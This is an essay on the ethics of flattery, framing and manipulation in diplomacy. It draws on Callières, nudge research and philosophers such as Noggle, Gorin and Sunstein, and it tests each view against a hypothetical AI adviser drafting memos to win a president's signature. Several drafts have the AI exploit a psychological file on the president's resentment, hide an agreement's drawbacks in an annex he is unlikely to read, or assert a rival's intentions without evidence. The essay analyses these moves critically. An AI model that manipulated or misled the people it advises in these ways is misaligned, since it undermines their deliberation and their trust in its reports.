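Khrushchev never supposed that Robert Kennedy was giving him impartial advice, and diplomats can defend courting foreign leaders in general on the same grounds. A leader knows that a foreign envoy works for someone else, and he judges the envoy's compliments accordingly. His staff can check the terms, and his own ambassadors use similar compliments abroad. Since both sides know and use these conventions, the argument goes, an envoy who stays within them does not betray the leader's trust.

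Callières similarly thought an envoy should seldom tell unwelcome truths at a foreign court, but owed his own master candid reports. He told of Don Estevan de Gamarre, a Spanish ambassador in the Low Countries who reported French victories accurately and never got a promotion. A relative on the king's council explained that his despatches were the problem. Gamarre began inventing reasons why the enemy would fail, and his career prospered, to Spain's harm. The king relied on Gamarre for news of the war in a way he would never have relied on a French envoy.

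Greenspan gives this distinction a philosophical basis in *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003). She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because the manipulator sets unfair terms of social exchange, "something on the order of price-fixing". People can give others permission to influence them in unusual ways. For example, students expect a teacher to show more enthusiasm than she feels, and a depressed person may want a friend to dwell on the bright side. Greenspan also sees no wrong in the hints and steering of ordinary conversation, as long as the listener can easily spot and resist them. Compliments between experienced diplomats would often meet this condition.

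But being able to see through an influence isn't always enough to make it acceptable. Greenspan describes a visibly agitated administrator who catches you just before a class to get your agreement on something serious. Even after you learn to put him off, she thinks you still have a complaint, because some of his agitation gets through to you and intrudes on your deliberation. By that reasoning, an envoy can't justify every trick by saying that A knows all envoys use them. A must also have accepted the practice, or at least be able to keep it from affecting A's deliberation.

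Greenspan adds that some manipulation, including flattery, depends on nobody saying openly what is happening. Kissinger's toasts to Sadat could still work after Madame Sadat's sigh because the people at the table already knew they were flattery. A compliment that would stop working if somebody called it flattery is harder to defend as a shared convention.

The argument from role is weaker if A believes the praise. A foreign envoy might answer that a head of government ought to know such praise is a convention, and often that would be fair. It is much less fair if the envoy has read in a file that A doesn't know this and has chosen the compliment for that reason, because the envoy is then relying on A to misunderstand the convention that was supposed to excuse it.

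Experience does not reliably protect people either. Callières recalled a Dutch ambassador in London who, in 1671, ridiculed the idea that England would attack his country, because Charles II had told his counsellors to convince him it would not. War began the next year. People can also consciously discount flattery and still respond to it. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta had people read a leaflet in which a clothing store praised their sense of style. The readers saw the sales motive and lowered their stated opinion of the store, but a test of their automatic reactions still showed a more favourable attitude. A store leaflet is very different from a summit, though praise for a president is better targeted.

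If A takes the speaker for a neutral adviser, the argument from role fails. He has no reason to discount what he hears, and he may not ask his staff to check it. The same would be true of an AI mediator that both presidents believed to be impartial. Speakers can avoid this problem by saying at the outset whom they work for, though any false praise would still be false.

### What flattery does to leaders

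*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) examines how flattery can harm the leaders who receive it. It reports seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all, on how observers judge a leader who grants a favour to a flatterer. In a pilot survey of 105 professionals in Singapore, 69 percent had seen a colleague flatter their leader, and 39 percent of those had seen the leader do the flatterer a favour.

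In the first main study, 181 academics read about a doctoral student who flatters a senior professor and then asks for help getting a job. Half read that the professor agreed, and half that the professor refused. Those who read that the professor agreed rated the professor as more naive (2.44 against 1.91 on a seven-point scale) and less competent, but warmer. They also thought academia was less fair.

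In the second study, 164 people competed for a $10 bonus in a laboratory contest. Each saw messages in which a supposed rival flattered the experimenter and asked for tips. When the experimenter gave the tips, participants rated the contest's organisers as less fair (4.10 against 5.17 out of seven) and were less willing to take part in another study with that experimenter (4.98 against 5.83). They did not rate the experimenter as less competent overall. In later studies of leaders whom observers already knew, the gain in warmth disappeared.

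Observers thought even the leaders who granted favours were only somewhat gullible, rating them well below the middle of the naivety scale. The favours in the first two studies also put other people at a disadvantage, whereas a missile agreement would benefit almost everyone. A might get away with signing for the sake of a compliment. But he craves esteem, and he would probably lose some if the memo in Draft 4 leaked and people thought it had worked on him.

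Flattery may also impair a leader's decisions. *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), by Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern, combined surveys of chief executives and their colleagues at American companies with company performance records. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement rated their own judgment and leadership more highly. They were also less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly, and the resulting poor performance made them more likely to lose their jobs. The study was observational, and overconfident executives may attract flatterers, so the causation could run partly the other way. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who would flatter A into an agreement he might later need to revise.

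There is better evidence for public praise of a real act. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* (Egel, 2025) reports a survey experiment about a hypothetical treaty banning the use of explosive weapons. Praise from other countries increased people's support for their own government joining, but shaming did not. In Putnam's terms, the praise enlarged the win-set. However, the experiment measured citizens' opinions, so we can infer little from it about how a president would react to praise of himself.

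### Courting a president in 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently flattered President Donald Trump in public, and he has often said he deserves the Nobel Peace Prize. In February 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, handed him an invitation from King Charles to a second state visit and stressed that this was unprecedented. In June Pakistan said it would nominate him for the prize, crediting him with helping to end its fighting with India that spring, although India denied that he had mediated. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave him a copy of a nomination letter in July, and Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, nominated him in August after a ceasefire with Thailand. In October South Korea gave him its highest decoration and a replica of an ancient gold crown.

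Mark Rutte, the secretary general of NATO, sent Trump a message before the alliance's summit in June 2025 saying that Europe would pay "in a BIG way" for its defence and that "it will be your win". Trump published it. Rutte's claim was partly true, since most allies were about to promise much higher spending and Trump had pressed them to do so. The message is an example of offering a leader credit for an agreement that others also wanted.

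Clear benefits from all this are hard to find. Cambodia's American tariff fell from 36 to 19 percent at about the time of the nomination, but Thailand got the same rate without nominating anyone. South Korea settled the details of a trade deal during Trump's visit, and three months later he threatened to raise its tariffs again. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European members of NATO over Greenland. He withdrew the threat after meeting Rutte, and their rapport may have helped, but European governments had also been preparing to retaliate and markets had fallen. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, openly defied Trump and still won tariff exemptions for coffee and beef in November 2025, when American food prices were a political problem.

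The 2025 prize went to the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado. She gave Trump her medal in January 2026, after American forces had captured Venezuela's president, but Trump kept working with the captured president's deputy. That same month he told Norway's prime minister that he no longer felt obliged "to think purely of Peace" because Norway had not given him the prize. An independent committee chooses the winner, so the prime minister could not have given it to him. A year of nominations may have made the disappointment worse. Countries that encourage a leader's wish for an honour they don't control risk this kind of reaction, and so would an AI that promised A a place in history.

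### Credit, courtesy and insincere praise

People use the word "flattery" for several things that should be judged differently. One is true credit, which means telling a leader something the speaker has grounds to believe about what he has done or what an act would bring him. Kennedy gave true credit when he called Khrushchev's decision statesmanlike, and saying so was also useful to Kennedy. The nominations are harder to judge. Pakistan's government may sincerely have believed that Trump ended the fighting, in which case it was giving credit even if India was right that he did not.

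Ceremonial courtesy includes toasts, decorations and forms of address, which neither side treats as evidence of what the speaker thinks. Insincere praise differs because the speaker presents it as a real judgment, and it works only if the listener takes it as one. The same sentence can be a courtesy in a toast and insincere praise in a private memo, where the reader expects to learn what the writer thinks.

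Draft 2 gives true credit, provided the AI has grounds for saying that signing first would probably be popular, which it could check by looking at how the press received similar agreements. The AI should tell A that the credit may not last, since notification will rarely make the news after the signing. This may disappoint him, but he would find out anyway, and a president who signed for lasting fame might lose interest in complying. The AI could also suggest some credit for B, perhaps for proposing the terms, so that A's speech doesn't spoil B's.

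Draft 4 is hardest to defend when the AI is A's adviser. A would read the line about how few statesmen see as far as he does as his adviser's assessment, which the AI has not made. The AI would be doing with A's character what Gamarre did with the king's war. If B's foreign ministry put the same line at the top of a formal letter, it would be closer to courtesy, and most presidents would skip over it. But a ministry that had read the file would know that A might not skip over it, and Callières would have told the ministry to praise a quality that A really has. The AI can mention an unpopular promise to a neighbour if A once kept one. If it can find nothing relevant to praise, it should leave praise out of the memo. B can still call A far-sighted in her toast at the signing.

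## The case from nudging: framing is unavoidable, so do it openly

Defenders of nudging start from the fact that a memo to A has to open with something. It could be the risk of war, the generals' worries or the credit for signing first, and the choice will probably affect what he decides.

### The cafeteria

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler make the argument with the example of a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever food comes early in the line. She could put the food that is best for them first, arrange it at random, start with whatever would make them fattest, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would recommend the random order or the fattening one. She may also be unable to respect what customers would choose on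 their own, because if their choices depend on the order, they may have no earlier preference.

Wording also affects patients' choices. They are far more likely to agree to a risky procedure if they hear that 90 percent of patients are alive after five years than if they hear that 10 percent are dead. Doctors are vulnerable to the same effect. A may have no settled view on missile notification either, in which case the AI can't simply find out what he prefers and write the proposal to fit.

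Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the director should put the dishes in the order that is best for her customers and leave every dish within reach. They apply the same reasoning to pensions, where some employers had greatly increased saving by enrolling workers automatically and letting them opt out. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they specify that the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

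The book defines a nudge as any feature of how a choice is arranged that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, counts reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges, but not taxes, subsidies or fines. The order of points in Drafts 2 and 3 is therefore a nudge. A large cash prize in Draft 1 would not be, though a purely honorary prize might be.

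The phrase "as judged by themselves" is a problem in A's case, because he would say that he wants renown and wants to see B come second. A memo that opens with outdoing B therefore seems to serve his ends as he judges them. A defender of nudging could answer that the test is how A would judge with all the relevant information. But then the AI has to give him that information, including the part that Draft 3 puts in an annex.

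Also, the agreement mainly benefits people other than A, those who would die in an accidental war. Sunstein and Thaler briefly suggest a related idea, "libertarian benevolence", which uses framing and defaults to help vulnerable third parties. That describes the AI's purpose better, but it is less reassuring than the original idea because the AI can no longer say that it steered A purely for his own good.

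### The crowded train

The main reply to the argument from inevitability is an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, no one is entitled to influence people on purpose just because they are always subject to some accidental influences of the same kind.

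The reply works against anyone who thinks inevitability is a complete defence, but less well against the cafeteria director. Jones could have stood still and left the crowd alone, whereas the director has to put the food somewhere. Once she knows that the order affects what people eat, even choosing it at random means knowingly letting some people eat worse. Jones also acted against his rival's interests, while she is trying to serve her customers'. So the director can fairly reject the complaint that she influenced people at all, but she still has to defend her purpose and her method.

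Something had to go on the first page of Draft 3, but the AI chose to open with the rivalry because it had read in the file that A resents B. It could have opened with the risk of war. The train example shows that the need to put something first doesn't justify that choice. But it doesn't settle whether the choice was wrong, which depends on whether it is wrong to play on a man's resentment.

The annex is easier to judge, because the argument that framing is unavoidable doesn't apply to it. A surgeon has to give either the survival rate or the death rate first, and she can still give both. The AI didn't have to put the drawbacks where A would not read them. It could have fitted a sentence about B's ships on the first page.

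### Defending it in public

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein endorse what they call the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. It bars a government from choosing any policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. One reason they give is that officials who break the rule risk embarrassment, or worse, if the facts come out. They consider respect the more important reason. They write that a government that adopts policies it could not defend in public treats its citizens "as tools for its own manipulation".

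Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that the principle was too weak, because an official can satisfy it by being willing to defend a nudge that nobody ever hears about. They wanted governments to tell people about nudges, even if the nudges then worked less well. Sunstein later asked for something closer to this, with public scrutiny in advance where feasible. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, trace this dispute and point out that a nudger might disclose how she has arranged the choice, what effect such an arrangement tends to have, or that she arranged it to have that effect.

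A can see that Draft 3 has an annex, and if he thinks about it, he may realise that he is likely to decide without reading the annex. But he has no way of knowing that the AI learned this from a file and put the drawbacks in the annex for that reason. He would not learn this from a general notice that the AI writes persuasively either.

De Marco and Douglas think an influence can be easy to resist even when people can't notice it. A diner who is set on having cake, for example, will reach past the fruit without realising that somebody put it there to tempt him. If De Marco and Douglas are right, the common argument for disclosure, that people can't easily resist what they can't notice, fails, and the case for openness has to rest on something else, such as respect. A could then have a complaint about the annex even though he could easily have turned the page.

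The principle also doesn't specify who counts as the public when the target is one man reading a private memo. The AI could publish Draft 2's sentence about credit in both countries without much embarrassment, but it could hardly let B read the first page of Draft 3. A strict version of the principle, though, would also have barred Kennedy's secret promise about the missiles in Turkey, which deceived third parties but not Khrushchev. It seems more sensible to require that an influence be defensible to its target, and to treat secrecy towards everyone else as a separate problem.

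### Do nudges survive disclosure?

If disclosure stopped nudges from working, following the publicity principle would mean giving up their benefits. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with advance directives, which tell doctors what treatment people want if they become too ill to say. Participants completed a hypothetical directive with some answers already selected. The researchers told some of them about the defaults beforehand and others afterwards, and gave them a chance to revise their answers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the defaults for specific treatments influenced final choices whether or not the researchers had disclosed them in advance. One of the researchers, David Hagmann, said this removed the ethical concern only if the default was the best option for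 the individual.

Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, tested a default contribution towards cutting carbon emissions in a laboratory experiment. They told some participants that the default might influence them, some what it was for, and some both. The default raised contributions, and none of these disclosures significantly changed its effect. Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2019), in *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, found that explaining how a default works could even strengthen its effect, possibly because people treat a default as a recommendation and the explanation makes it clearer. This presumably depends on trust. Krijnen and colleagues (2018) argue that people consider what the designer believes and intends, and may do the opposite of what the designer wanted.

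These results suggest that nudges keep working when they are disclosed, so disclosure may protect people less than expected. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) also found that telling people how a default was meant to sway them did not reduce its effect, apparently because they didn't know how to correct for it. Getting them to spell out their own preferences about the options helped more. An adviser who wants A to judge for himself might therefore admit to the framing and also ask A what he wants from an agreement with B before showing him a draft.

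None of these experiments tested anything like Draft 3. The researchers disclosed defaults, and the participants could already see all the options. To disclose the annex fully, the AI would have to tell A that it had put the costs there because it expected him not to look, and he would then probably look.

### How much nudges do

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 67th percentile of people who had not been nudged. It also found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish successful experiments and failed ones go unpublished. Later that year, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues) reanalysed the same data and reached a corrected estimate of 0.04, with a range that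 included zero. It also reported that effects varied a great deal between studies, so some nudges may well work.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids selective publication by using the full records of two units that run nudge trials for American government agencies, covering 126 trials and about 23 million people. On average, these nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Because the units' records include the failures, 1.4 points is probably the best guide to the effect of an ordinary government letter or email. It is a weaker guide to the effect of defaults, which the units rarely tested.

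An effect of 1.4 points is valuable to a government that writes to a million people, since about 14,000 more of them will respond. It's much less useful to an AI that needs a single signature. If framing raised A's chance of signing from 50 to 51.4 percent, the AI would do better to spend its effort improving the terms. A framing fitted to A personally might do more, but we can't estimate how much from these averages.

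One well-studied nudge compares people with each other, as Draft 3 does. The company Opower sent American households letters that compared their energy use with that of similar neighbours. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed trials with about 600,000 households and found that the letters cut electricity use by about 2 percent, similar to the short-run effect of a price rise of 11 to 20 percent. The heaviest users cut their use by 6.3 percent and the lightest by 0.3 percent.

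The letters may have worked by making people competitive, or just by showing them what was normal. Either way, a household could do well without any particular neighbour doing badly, and the company sent the same kind of letter to everyone in the programme. The closest equivalent for A would be a sentence saying that Washington and Moscow have notified each other of launches since 1988, and that India and Pakistan also notify each other. That sentence would compare him with other leaders without requiring B to lose.

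### Are leaders harder to frame?

A head of government might seem hard to sway by framing, because he has experience and staff, and people try to influence him all day. Sheffer and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* by giving decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and comparing their answers with those of ordinary citizens. One was a version of a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. A programme that saves 200 for certain is the same as one in which 400 certainly die, but people tend to accept it under the first description and gamble on saving everyone under the second.

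The wording strongly affected the politicians too. They were also more attached than citizens to whichever policy the researchers described as the status quo, and more willing to keep putting resources into a failing project. Sheffer and colleagues concluded that politicians were at least as prone to these errors as citizens.

The politicians answered hypothetical questions without the officials who would normally check a proposal, whereas A's generals would certainly mention B's ships if he asked them. Few legislators ever become heads of government, either. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that high office makes someone immune to these biases. The attachment to the status quo also matters, because A's status quo is silence. Even a neutral memo may leave him biased against signing, so an honest adviser has a reason to explain the disadvantages of silence clearly.

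### A nudge for one reader

The cafeteria director sets out one counter for everybody, and anyone can walk in and criticise it. Governments can publish a general nudge before they use it. But nobody outside A's office would see the AI's memo until after he had signed, if ever. The AI also knows A's weaknesses, while the director doesn't know each customer's. Sunstein and Thaler treat the freedom to refuse as protection against a planner's mistakes, but that protection is weaker when the planner chose the framing because it makes this particular person unlikely to refuse.

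Sunstein's later book, *Manipulation* (2025), is about where nudging ends and manipulation begins. He describes early on how Cambridge Analytica used data on about 87 million Facebook users to build psychological profiles and aim political messages at them. A former employee said the idea was to exploit what the firm knew about people and "target their inner demons". Sunstein says only that the company thought it could change votes this way. The AI's file on A is the same kind of profile, but it covers only one person.

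Sunstein's definition of manipulation has shifted. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he called an act manipulative if it did not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice, which could cover much ordinary charm. In a 2025 interview on *Conversations with Tyler*, he described commercial manipulation as trickery that makes it very hard for people to deliberate. He thinks manipulation is wrong because it insults people's dignity and because, as he argues in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who usually know less about their lives. But he doesn't think it is always wrong on balance. A doctor might be right to manipulate a patient out of a serious risk to her health.

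Sunstein would probably condemn the annex, even though all the drawbacks of Draft 3 that it lists are accurate. In the interview, he discussed sellers who put a condition where buyers are unlikely to find it. The host, Tyler Cowen, called that fraud, but Sunstein disagreed: "If the term is there, no fraud, just manipulation."

It's harder to say what he would think of the first page. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025), he writes that a nudge is less likely to face a convincing objection when it has a legitimate aim, is fully transparent and is open to public scrutiny, though he accepts that some well-meant nudges are still manipulative. The aim here is legitimate. To be fully transparent, the AI would have to tell A that it opened with B because A resents her, and A might then ask for a different first page.

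## The view that manipulation spoils the leader's reasoning

If A learned why the memo opened with B, he might object that the first page had affected his judgment in a way he didn't accept. Many philosophers think manipulation consists of this kind of damage to a person's thinking. They disagree about what the damage is, and every definition so far has met a plausible counterexample. They argue mostly by testing definitions against imagined cases. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, warn that the intuitions used in these tests may mostly be those of philosophers from rich Western countries.

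### Influence that A cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they aren't conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), discusses advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers, who can see the advertisements but not why they received them. The annex in Draft 3 fits the definition well, because A could not easily find out why the drawbacks are there.

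The difficulty is that some manipulation is obvious, as Klenk argues in *(Online) manipulation*. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, gives the example of a television advertisement against Barry Goldwater, a candidate for American president in 1964. A child counts flowers, a nuclear bomb goes off, and a narrator hints that electing Goldwater could mean war. People often cite the advertisement as manipulation, though any viewer could tell it was meant to frighten them. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything either. And some hidden influence is harmless. If the AI picked a typeface that keeps people reading, A would probably never find out, but few would say it had manipulated him.

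The political theorist Gregory Whitfield thinks manipulation depends on the influencer's intention. In *On the concept of political manipulation*, he says an influencer manipulates people whenever he intentionally tries to make them want, intend or do something other than what he thinks they want or intend, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" his intentions towards them. Shakespeare's Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while plotting to destroy him, is a clear case. The definition also explains what is wrong with Draft 3, even though A knows the AI wants his signature. If A complained about the annex, the AI could reply that technical drawbacks usually go in annexes.

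The nagging teenager is a problem for Whitfield too, because everyone knows what the teenager wants. Whitfield answers that manipulators don't have to keep their intentions secret, as long as they can plausibly deny them. But nagging seems to work just as well without plausible deniability. His definition also requires the influencer to be changing the target's mind. If the AI believed that A already meant to sign, and invented the story about B just to be safe, it would be deceiving A but not manipulating him by this definition.

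### Leading A astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that manipulators lead people astray. He defines manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions violate the norms that govern them. Under these norms, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to them only when they are relevant. Desires should match what people believe they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make facts stand out only as much as those facts matter.

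Iago is again the best example. He feeds Othello insinuations and misleading clues, such as a misplaced handkerchief, until Othello believes that his wife is unfaithful and kills her in a jealous rage. Noggle's definition also covers deliberate omissions. He mentions charities that don't tell donors how much of their money goes on salaries and other overheads. The annex in Draft 3 is a milder example of this kind of omission.

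Noggle uses "norms" to mean whatever the influencer thinks would be ideal for the target. His first reason is that lying works the same way, since people who say what they believe aren't lying even if they are wrong. His second is that a rule against manipulation is of little use unless people can tell when they are breaking it. He accepts that, on this definition, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anyone, though the racist may be doing something worse.

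This consequence is harder to accept in A's case. The AI might sincerely think that A's generals exaggerate the danger from B's ships, and put the information about the ships in the annex so that it wouldn't mislead him. By its own standards, the AI would be improving his judgment. Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* examines a similar practice, in which someone argues honestly for a claim she believes but leaves out a true fact because she fears that her listener would wrongly take it as evidence against it. A could fairly complain that he should have been the one to decide how much the ships mattered. So sincerity doesn't seem to be enough to clear an adviser of manipulation.

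In another trickery account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudia Mills says that a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". Anne Barnhill's trickery account covers only direct influence on people's attitudes, so it excludes the prize in Draft 1. She also requires that the faults this influence produces typically go against the target's own interest, or probably do so in the circumstances. Draft 3 still counts as manipulation because deciding without looking at the costs is typically bad for people, even though signing would probably be good for A.

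Draft 5 exposes a small gap in the trickery account. The AI has no evidence that B is about to sign, but it may not believe that she isn't. In that case, it isn't trying to make A believe something it thinks is false. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, would extend the account to cover "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for things people say without caring whether they are true. Adding a norm that beliefs should rest on evidence would also close the gap.

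### Keeping A from his reasons

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that a manipulator can also use good reasons. In one of his examples, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything he told you was true and useful, yet if you later read about the plan in his journal, you would reasonably think he had been manipulating you.

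In another example, Candidate Green cares only about global warming. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then devotes herself to climate measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin asks us to assume that the popular policies were the best ones, so her voters had good reasons to support them. This example is less convincing than the first, because Green kept quiet about her real priority, and Noggle could call that an ordinary omission.

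Gorin also objects that Noggle overlooks manipulation for a person's own good, where the manipulator approves of what the target ends up doing. Noggle can reply that his norms govern the target's beliefs, desires and emotions, not his behaviour. So the AI can be sure that A ought to sign and still manipulate him by getting him to sign on the basis of a false belief.

In later work Gorin described manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". One way to check for this is to ask whether an adviser would have written the same memo if the agreement had been bad. If so, her advice wasn't tracking the reasons, even if each reason she gave was good. Gorin's description is close to the view that manipulators are indifferent to reasons.

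Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational influences that make a person's deliberation worse. A doctor might frame survival rates to help a severely depressed patient choose as they would when well. Hanna's account would probably not count this as manipulation, because the patient deliberates better as a result. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong.

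Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they should or do it for the wrong reason. He notes, for example, that governments sometimes conceal the real aims of a war because the public wouldn't support it if it knew them. Citizens may reason well from what they have heard, and the government relies on this. The friend who planned a lie is a harder case for Renzo, because he never made you respond badly to any reason. Renzo might answer that the friend's plan as a whole was meant to make you do so.

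The main difficulty for all these accounts is that "reasons" can mean several things. A's reasons could be whatever he cares about, whatever he would care about if he knew all the facts, or moral reasons that apply to him whether he cares or not. The choice of meaning hardly matters for Draft 3, since the costs of the agreement are reasons in every sense, but it could change the verdict on Draft 2.

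### Manipulation as making someone err

Noggle's 2025 book broadens his earlier account by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be adopting a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, or it can be akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Including akrasia lets Noggle explain how a teenager's nagging can be manipulative. A parent who gives in and buys the phone may believe nothing false, but she does something she thinks she shouldn't.

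On this account, Draft 3 may also have a problem unrelated to the annex. A may have resolved never to let his resentment of B decide policy. If he reads the first page and signs to spite her, he acts against his own judgment, even if he knows all the costs.

Giving in to pressure isn't always a mistake, however. If the parent is ill and a week of nagging would be worse for her than the price of a phone, buying it is sensible, but the teenager still seems to have manipulated her. Cohen questions whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies introduce a 2026 debate in which Cohen and Noggle criticise each other's accounts.

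### Is renown a reason for A to sign?

In Draft 2, the AI accurately tells A that signing first would probably bring him credit. Whether this spoils his reasoning depends on whether credit is a good reason for him to sign, and the definitions don't settle that.

A could say that the prospect of being admired does give him a reason, because being admired makes his life go better or at least because he wants it. Employers mention the salary in job advertisements on the same assumption. If he is right, the AI has pointed out something true and relevant, and leaving it out might deprive him of information he would want. Draft 2 is then not manipulative on any of these accounts. But A also wants to outdo B, so he could defend the first page of Draft 3 in the same way, which would leave the annex as the only fault.

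A stricter answer is that his renown doesn't count as a reason for him to sign as president. A judge might win a promotion by ruling for the government. She has a personal reason to want the promotion, but as a judge she has to ignore it. Raz called a reason for disregarding other reasons "exclusionary". If A's office gives him an exclusionary reason to disregard his own fame, the AI is inviting him to consider something he should ignore. An AI that believed this, but still presented credit as a reason to sign, would be manipulating him by Mills's definition. To avoid that, it would have to drop the sentence about credit or replace it with one about the public, such as that the agreement is popular enough to outlast A's time in office.

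This view seems too strict. Presidents face re-election partly so that they will care what voters think, and Madison was counting on ambition too. One could reply that constitutions appeal to ambition only as insurance against bad presidents, and that a good president would still decide purely on the merits. That position is consistent, but it implies that a good president would simply ignore the prize in Draft 1 too. We also treat esteem differently from money. Officials often have to step aside from decisions that would enrich them, but we don't expect a president to step aside because signing a treaty would make him popular.

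A's renown may also be a real reason to which he gives too much weight. Noggle's example is a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese, so he sulks. His preference does matter, and she already knew about it, so he hasn't deceived her. But he is trying to make it count for more than it should when it isn't his turn. Similarly, A's renown might properly decide between two equally good treaties, but it should count for very little beside the risk of war. The AI knows from the file that A will give his renown much more weight than that.

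This seems the most plausible of the three answers. It explains why we don't mind a president enjoying good press, but would condemn one who signed a bad treaty to get it.

On this view, Draft 2 is manipulative only if the AI is trying to distort A's judgment more than it is already distorted, since Noggle makes that a condition of manipulation. A craves renown and has probably thought about the headlines already, so one accurate sentence about them, alongside the full merits and drawbacks, may not change his judgment much. If the AI adds that the press will lose interest in a few weeks, he may even come to expect less publicity than he did before. The AI would be manipulating him if it mentioned the headlines on every page, hoping that he would think about nothing else.

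A could still sign for a bad reason. In an invented example, the agreement's benefits are worth 5 and its costs 4, so he should sign. But he values the benefits at only 2, because he finds it hard to imagine a war that doesn't happen. He also counts the credit as 3 when it is really worth 0.5. His total is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, so he signs. This is the right choice, but he makes it only because one error offsets the other. If the AI planned it that way, Renzo would call it manipulation, because A is acting for the wrong reason.

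The AI would do better to correct A's undervaluation of the benefits. Noggle doesn't consider it manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener takes their suffering as seriously as he should. The AI could likewise describe the 1995 rocket scare in detail.

### Reasons the adviser does not share

The political theorist Keith Dowding thinks persuaders in a democracy shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves or to emotions they don't share. He was describing ideal persuasion, so an appeal could fall short of this demanding standard without being manipulative.

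One of Gorin's examples shows why the standard is attractive. A candidate quotes Scripture to win over religious voters, although he doubts that God exists. The voters support him because they conclude that he is like them. The AI presumably has no interest in A's glory, just as the candidate has none in Scripture, and it doesn't resent B. A strict reading of Dowding's standard would therefore rule out both the sentence about credit in Draft 2 and the first page of Draft 3.

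The strict reading would also rule out a lot of ordinary help. A vegetarian waiter can tell a customer that the steak is good tonight, even though that is no reason for the waiter to order it. Whitfield has objected that Dowding's conditions exclude honest arguments from premises that only the listener accepts. John Rawls allowed such arguments, which he called conjecture, as long as speakers were sincere and made clear that they didn't hold the premises themselves. The candidate could have avoided misleading anyone about himself by saying that he wasn't a believer, but that the voters' own Scripture required them to welcome strangers.

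A more reasonable standard would let persuaders appeal to what someone else cares about, if they believe it gives that person a reason to act and don't pretend to care about it themselves. Draft 2 meets this standard if the AI thinks A's renown gives him some reason to sign, but not if it thinks his office rules out renown as a reason altogether. The tone of Draft 3's first page would also matter. The AI could say matter-of-factly that signing this week would put A's name before B's, but if it gloated over B's embarrassment, it would be faking resentment.

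### Why renown is not evidence

Even if A's renown is a reason to sign, it isn't a reason to believe what the AI tells him about the agreement. A personal benefit can count in favour of signing because signing can be better or worse for him. But what he would gain by signing doesn't affect whether B's ships would learn anything from watching his tests.

Probability theory makes this precise. A fact E is evidence for a claim H if E is more likely when H is true than when it is false:

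P(E | H) > P(E | not H).

Let H be the claim that B's ships would learn nothing useful, and E the fact that the press will praise A for signing. Reporters don't know what the ships could learn, so E is equally likely whether or not H is true, and A should be exactly as worried about the ships after hearing about the praise as before. The same would be true if somebody offered him a million dollars to believe that the ships were harmless. He would have a reason to want to believe it, and perhaps to avoid his generals, but no more evidence that it was true.

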